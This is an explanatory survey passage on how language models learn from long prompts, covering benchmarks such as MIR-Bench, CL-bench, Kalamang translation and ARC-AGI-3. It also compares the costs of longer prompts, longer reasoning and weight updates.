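The performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of 2024, levelled off early on Clinic-150 as the prompt grew from 50 to 3,000 examples. They improved partly by giving fewer answers that weren't on the list of labels, so they were partly learning the format from the additional examples.

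### Finding a rule from thousands of examples

Copying a similar example is much less useful when every input has its own output. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 693 functions from introductory programming exercises and generated thousands of input-output pairs for each. They gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 pairs from a function and asked for its output on a new input, which was usually slightly harder than the examples. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy, and most models stopped improving at 256 examples or fewer.

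Yan and colleagues also chose 300 functions for which they expected more examples to help. Six models reached these accuracies on them:

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 37% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
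| Mistral Large 2 | 36% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Even on functions selected to favor long prompts, going from 16 to 64 examples added at most five points, and going from 256 to 1,024 added nothing. The size of the context window doesn't explain this, because at most 1% of prompts with 1,024 examples exceeded it.

To test whether the models used the additional examples, Yan and colleagues compared them with repeats. They repeated either a set of 16 examples or just one of them until the prompt was as long as a normal many-shot prompt. New examples worked better than repeats, so the models did gain from being shown more of the mapping, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples.

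Comparing the two kinds of repetition helps to explain why. In prompts of 2,048 examples, accuracy was generally no lower when one example appeared 2,033 times and the other 15 once each than when all 16 appeared equally often, even though the 15 should be hard to find among so many copies. Yan and colleagues infer that the models can find useful examples but do worse when they have to combine too many of them.

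Errors in the examples did little harm to the models' accuracy. With 64 examples, it dropped only slightly when fewer than one in eight outputs were wrong, and it stayed decent when three in four were. A majority vote would fail at that error rate if the wrong outputs agreed with one another, so the models must have found the rule some other way. They may have recognized it, because the functions came from well-known programming tests. The inputs and outputs were new, but a model that had seen those exercises in training would need only a few correct examples to identify the function.

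### Why accuracy stops rising

The softmax in attention offers one explanation for the distraction. Suppose that a head gives the most useful example a score higher by s than each of the other N − 1. That example's share of the attention is

share = eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1)

If s is 5, the share is 60% with 100 examples, 13% with 1,000 and 1.5% with 10,000. To keep the share at 60%, s would have to increase by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of examples. A smaller share is harmless if the other examples have the same answer or cancel out, but harmful if they shift the prediction toward a different answer. This may be why classification, where many examples have the same label, is affected less than tasks with a different output for each input.

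Studies disagree on how often adding examples makes results worse. Bertsch and colleagues found no significant drop on their datasets. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and that Qwen2.5-7B did best with 256 examples on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Those drops are small, but *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier studies, including Agarwal and colleagues', in which the largest number of examples did not always give the best result.

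Accuracy can also level off while the examples still contain a lot of information the model hasn't used. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) uses tables of data to compare a Qwen model with a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. It also tests a language model trained further for many-shot prompts.

| Dataset | Examples | Qwen | With many-shot training | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
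| Sylvine | 8 | 61% | 56% | 60% |
| Sylvine | 512 | 60% | 84% | 91% |
| Splice | 8 | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Splice | 512 | 49% | 53% | 91% |

On both datasets, the random forest reached 91%, while Qwen reached only 60% and 49% from the same examples. The further training for long prompts closed most of the gap on Sylvine but very little on Splice. So Qwen's original accuracy on Sylvine was not a fixed limit of in-context learning.

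### New knowledge in long documents

Long prompts can also hold rules, manuals and records instead of labelled examples. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 such texts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One text sets out the laws of a fictional country, and another is a manual for invented drone software. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so models given the texts could hardly have relied on what they already knew.

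Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

These scores sound worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve only 25% of the tasks. The models may therefore have learned much of what the texts contained, but not reliably enough to complete a task without a mistake.

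The models averaged 11.8% on the hardest tasks, which required them to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment. This was about six percentage points lower than their average on tasks where the text stated the rules. The gap fits the results for functions, since finding a rule in many observations requires combining them.

Accuracy fell as inputs got longer in all the models Dou and colleagues compared, and in Claude Opus 4.5 it fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Some of the decline could come from harder tasks, because the tasks that required discovery also had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 for the other types. Adding irrelevant text to the short inputs would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

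A follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), tried twelve methods of improving how models handle these texts and found limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the text, and about 72% to an explicit statement, so in most cases the models missed information that was in the prompt. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends the approach to charts, maps and scanned pages, with separate levels for finding information, applying it and learning new knowledge from it.

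### Learning a language from a grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues (2023) built a test of Kalamang translation around a linguist's grammar book. Google found that a Gemini model did about as well on it as a person. The result seems impressive, but it left open whether the model had used the book's explanations. The comparison was also imperfect, because the person did not speak Kalamang fluently and rated both the model's translations and their own.

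In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with the correct one in short sequences of letters and words. The token counts here are roughly the number of words and punctuation marks.

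| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The whole book added 23.4 points to translation into Kalamang, and its examples alone added 19.8, or 85% of that. For translation into English, the examples alone did slightly better than the whole book. The explanations made up more than 80% of the text. They helped when the model had nothing else, but added little when it also had the examples.

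The whole book's remaining advantage for translation into Kalamang also shrank, to 0.7 points, when Aycock and colleagues presented the example sentences with notes on each word. They found that scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The book's explanations also quote Kalamang words, which may be why they helped on their own. But the comparison covered only a dozen or so prompts, so the correlation doesn't rule out a small contribution from the grammar itself.

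The 800-token prompt produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did, with less than 1% of the text. It contained five examples for each word in the sentence to be translated, chosen because they had similar words. In classification, too, a few similar examples worked as well as a long prompt of random ones.

For languages the model already knew, a grammar's explanations could make translation worse. From Guarani into English, Gemini scored 41.3 with no material, 41.8 with the grammar's examples, 38.7 with the whole grammar and 34.5 with only its explanations.

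Models can still use grammatical information in some forms. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell correct Kalamang sentences from ones with their words rearranged. Adding a summary of the language's features, such as its word order, to the examples raised accuracy by up to three points. So the explanations may have failed partly because linguists wrote them to describe the language, not to teach it, and partly because translation depends heavily on knowing the words.

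Later work mostly supports these doubts. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a study in which grammatical information didn't improve translation, and asking the model to reason through it step by step made the results worse. However, *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes translations made using a grammar and dictionary as almost usable for several languages, with chrF++ scores of 25 to 55.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) avoids the problem of badly suited textbooks by using invented languages with exact rules. The prompt contains the complete grammar, which the model has to apply to a sentence. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer. The most common errors were recalling the wrong word, making one up and leaving a word untranslated. These are partly failures to look up words, and exact rules don't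 help a model that can't reliably find the entries they refer to.

### Examples, reasoning and weight updates

A longer prompt is one form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when the model is run. Another form is to have the model write out more reasoning before it answers. A third, test-time training, uses the same examples to update the model's weights, so it is no longer in-context learning.

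#### What a longer prompt costs

Each token in a prompt passes through the model's weights, which takes about two operations per weight. This part of the cost grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Attention grows faster, because it compares each token with itself and all earlier ones. A prompt of n tokens has

n(n + 1) / 2

such pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a pair takes about four operations for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state at each of the 32 layers, or about 524,000 in total.

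| Tokens in the prompt | Pairs | Total operations, in trillions | Share due to attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 16 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 190 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 4,200 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 280,000 | 94% |

Llama's context window is limited to 128,000 tokens, so the last row only illustrates the trend. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the computation by about 11, but going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by about 66. Computation grows more slowly in models where some layers attend only to nearby positions.

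A program can store the keys and values of the examples and reuse them for every new question. The model then processes the examples only once, although each new token still has to attend to all of them. This works only if the examples stay the same, so choosing examples similar to each question loses much of the benefit.

#### What reasoning and training cost

The prices of commercial models give a rough comparison between reading a prompt and writing out reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A prompt of 900,000 tokens would cost $9, the same as 180,000 tokens of written reasoning.

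Training on examples takes more computation at the start than putting them in the prompt, but less for each question afterwards. Suppose a task has 1,000 examples of 25 tokens each. Reading them once as a prompt takes Llama-3.1-8B about 560 trillion operations. A training step takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, so five training passes through the examples take about 6,000 trillion. If the program reread the whole prompt for each question, training would take less computation in total after about 11 questions. If it stored the prompt's keys and values, the prompt would add only a third of a trillion operations to a 25-token question, and training would take less in total only after about 17,000 questions.

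#### What each can supply

| Method | What it can supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More examples | Facts and mappings that the weights don't contain | Attention to a long prompt |
| Longer reasoning | Intermediate results, worked out from the prompt and the weights | Writing tokens one after another |
| Weight updates | Learning from more examples than fit in a prompt | Training, and a separate version of the model for each task |

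Reasoning adds no observations of its own, so it can't reveal a special case that no example shows. It can help a model combine what is already in the prompt, as it did when reasoning models reconstructed lines, but not grids, from random pairs or walks. (The repeated layers in the looped models of Kapl and colleagues also spend more computation on the same prompt, but without writing anything.)

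Reasoning has shown only modest benefits for learning from long prompts. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% with low reasoning effort and 23.7% with high. On MIR-Bench, most models did worse when Yan and colleagues required them to write out their reasoning, and the loss grew with the number of examples. Those models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for models with more training in reasoning.

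A model can also write its reasoning as a program for a computer to run. Yan and colleagues conclude that this makes poor use of additional examples, but their results are more mixed. In three of six models, the change in accuracy from 16 to 1,024 examples was more favourable with programs than without.

In some comparisons, training a model's weights on examples has worked better than putting examples in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues found that with few examples, in-context learning usually beat LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On most datasets, training all the weights on far more examples than a prompt could hold gave the best results. On Clinic-150, no form of training beat a prompt with the same number of examples.

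Aycock and colleagues trained a translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's Kalamang example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. Gemini scored higher when translating into English, with 33.1 to the smaller model's 28.6, presumably helped by its much better command of English.

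Researchers are also looking for ways for a model to retain what a long text teaches without rereading it. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the Kalamang material to test learning from text through weight updates, and *Cartridges* (2025) uses it to test replacing the full text in the prompt with a compact trained representation.

### Learning unseen rules in ARC-AGI-3

Unlike these tests, where somebody else chooses the examples, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) has the model produce its own by acting in games without instructions and watching what happens. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player may have a few keys to press or squares to click, and has to find out both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number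 people need.

The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on knowing what they mean. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard one lets the model keep notes of its choice as it plays. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The full test cost $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

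The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the harness handled the context. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. On these games, keeping useful context mattered more than reasoning longer. Astra's score in the standard harness is the one comparable with other models' scores, which also came from that harness.

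Astra's results are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from its own experience, but it is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. On the earlier ARC puzzles, Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours although the prompt never mentioned them, which suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the private games in the new test to differ from the public ones, but practice on other games could still have taught a model how to explore and test rules.

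The best-known success of weight updates also came on those earlier puzzles. Each puzzle shows only a handful of examples of a rule that no other puzzle uses. Test-time training helped the best entry in the 2024 contest score 53.5% on the first version, and a model with four billion weights won in 2025 with 24% on the harder second version. Reasoning models with fixed weights have since made rapid progress on both versions, so training on a puzzle's own examples is not the only way to learn its rule.

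Neither of Astra's scores is evidence about its hidden states. ARC Prize reports that the model described the games as compact sets of logical rules in its own shorthand. The model wrote these descriptions as text and could follow them as it would any other rules in its prompt. Its hidden states might also come to mirror the layout of a game, as Llama's mirror a grid of words, but outside researchers can't inspect them. With an open model that could play these games, researchers could compare its hidden states before and after it discovered a rule, then test whether changing those states changed its next move.
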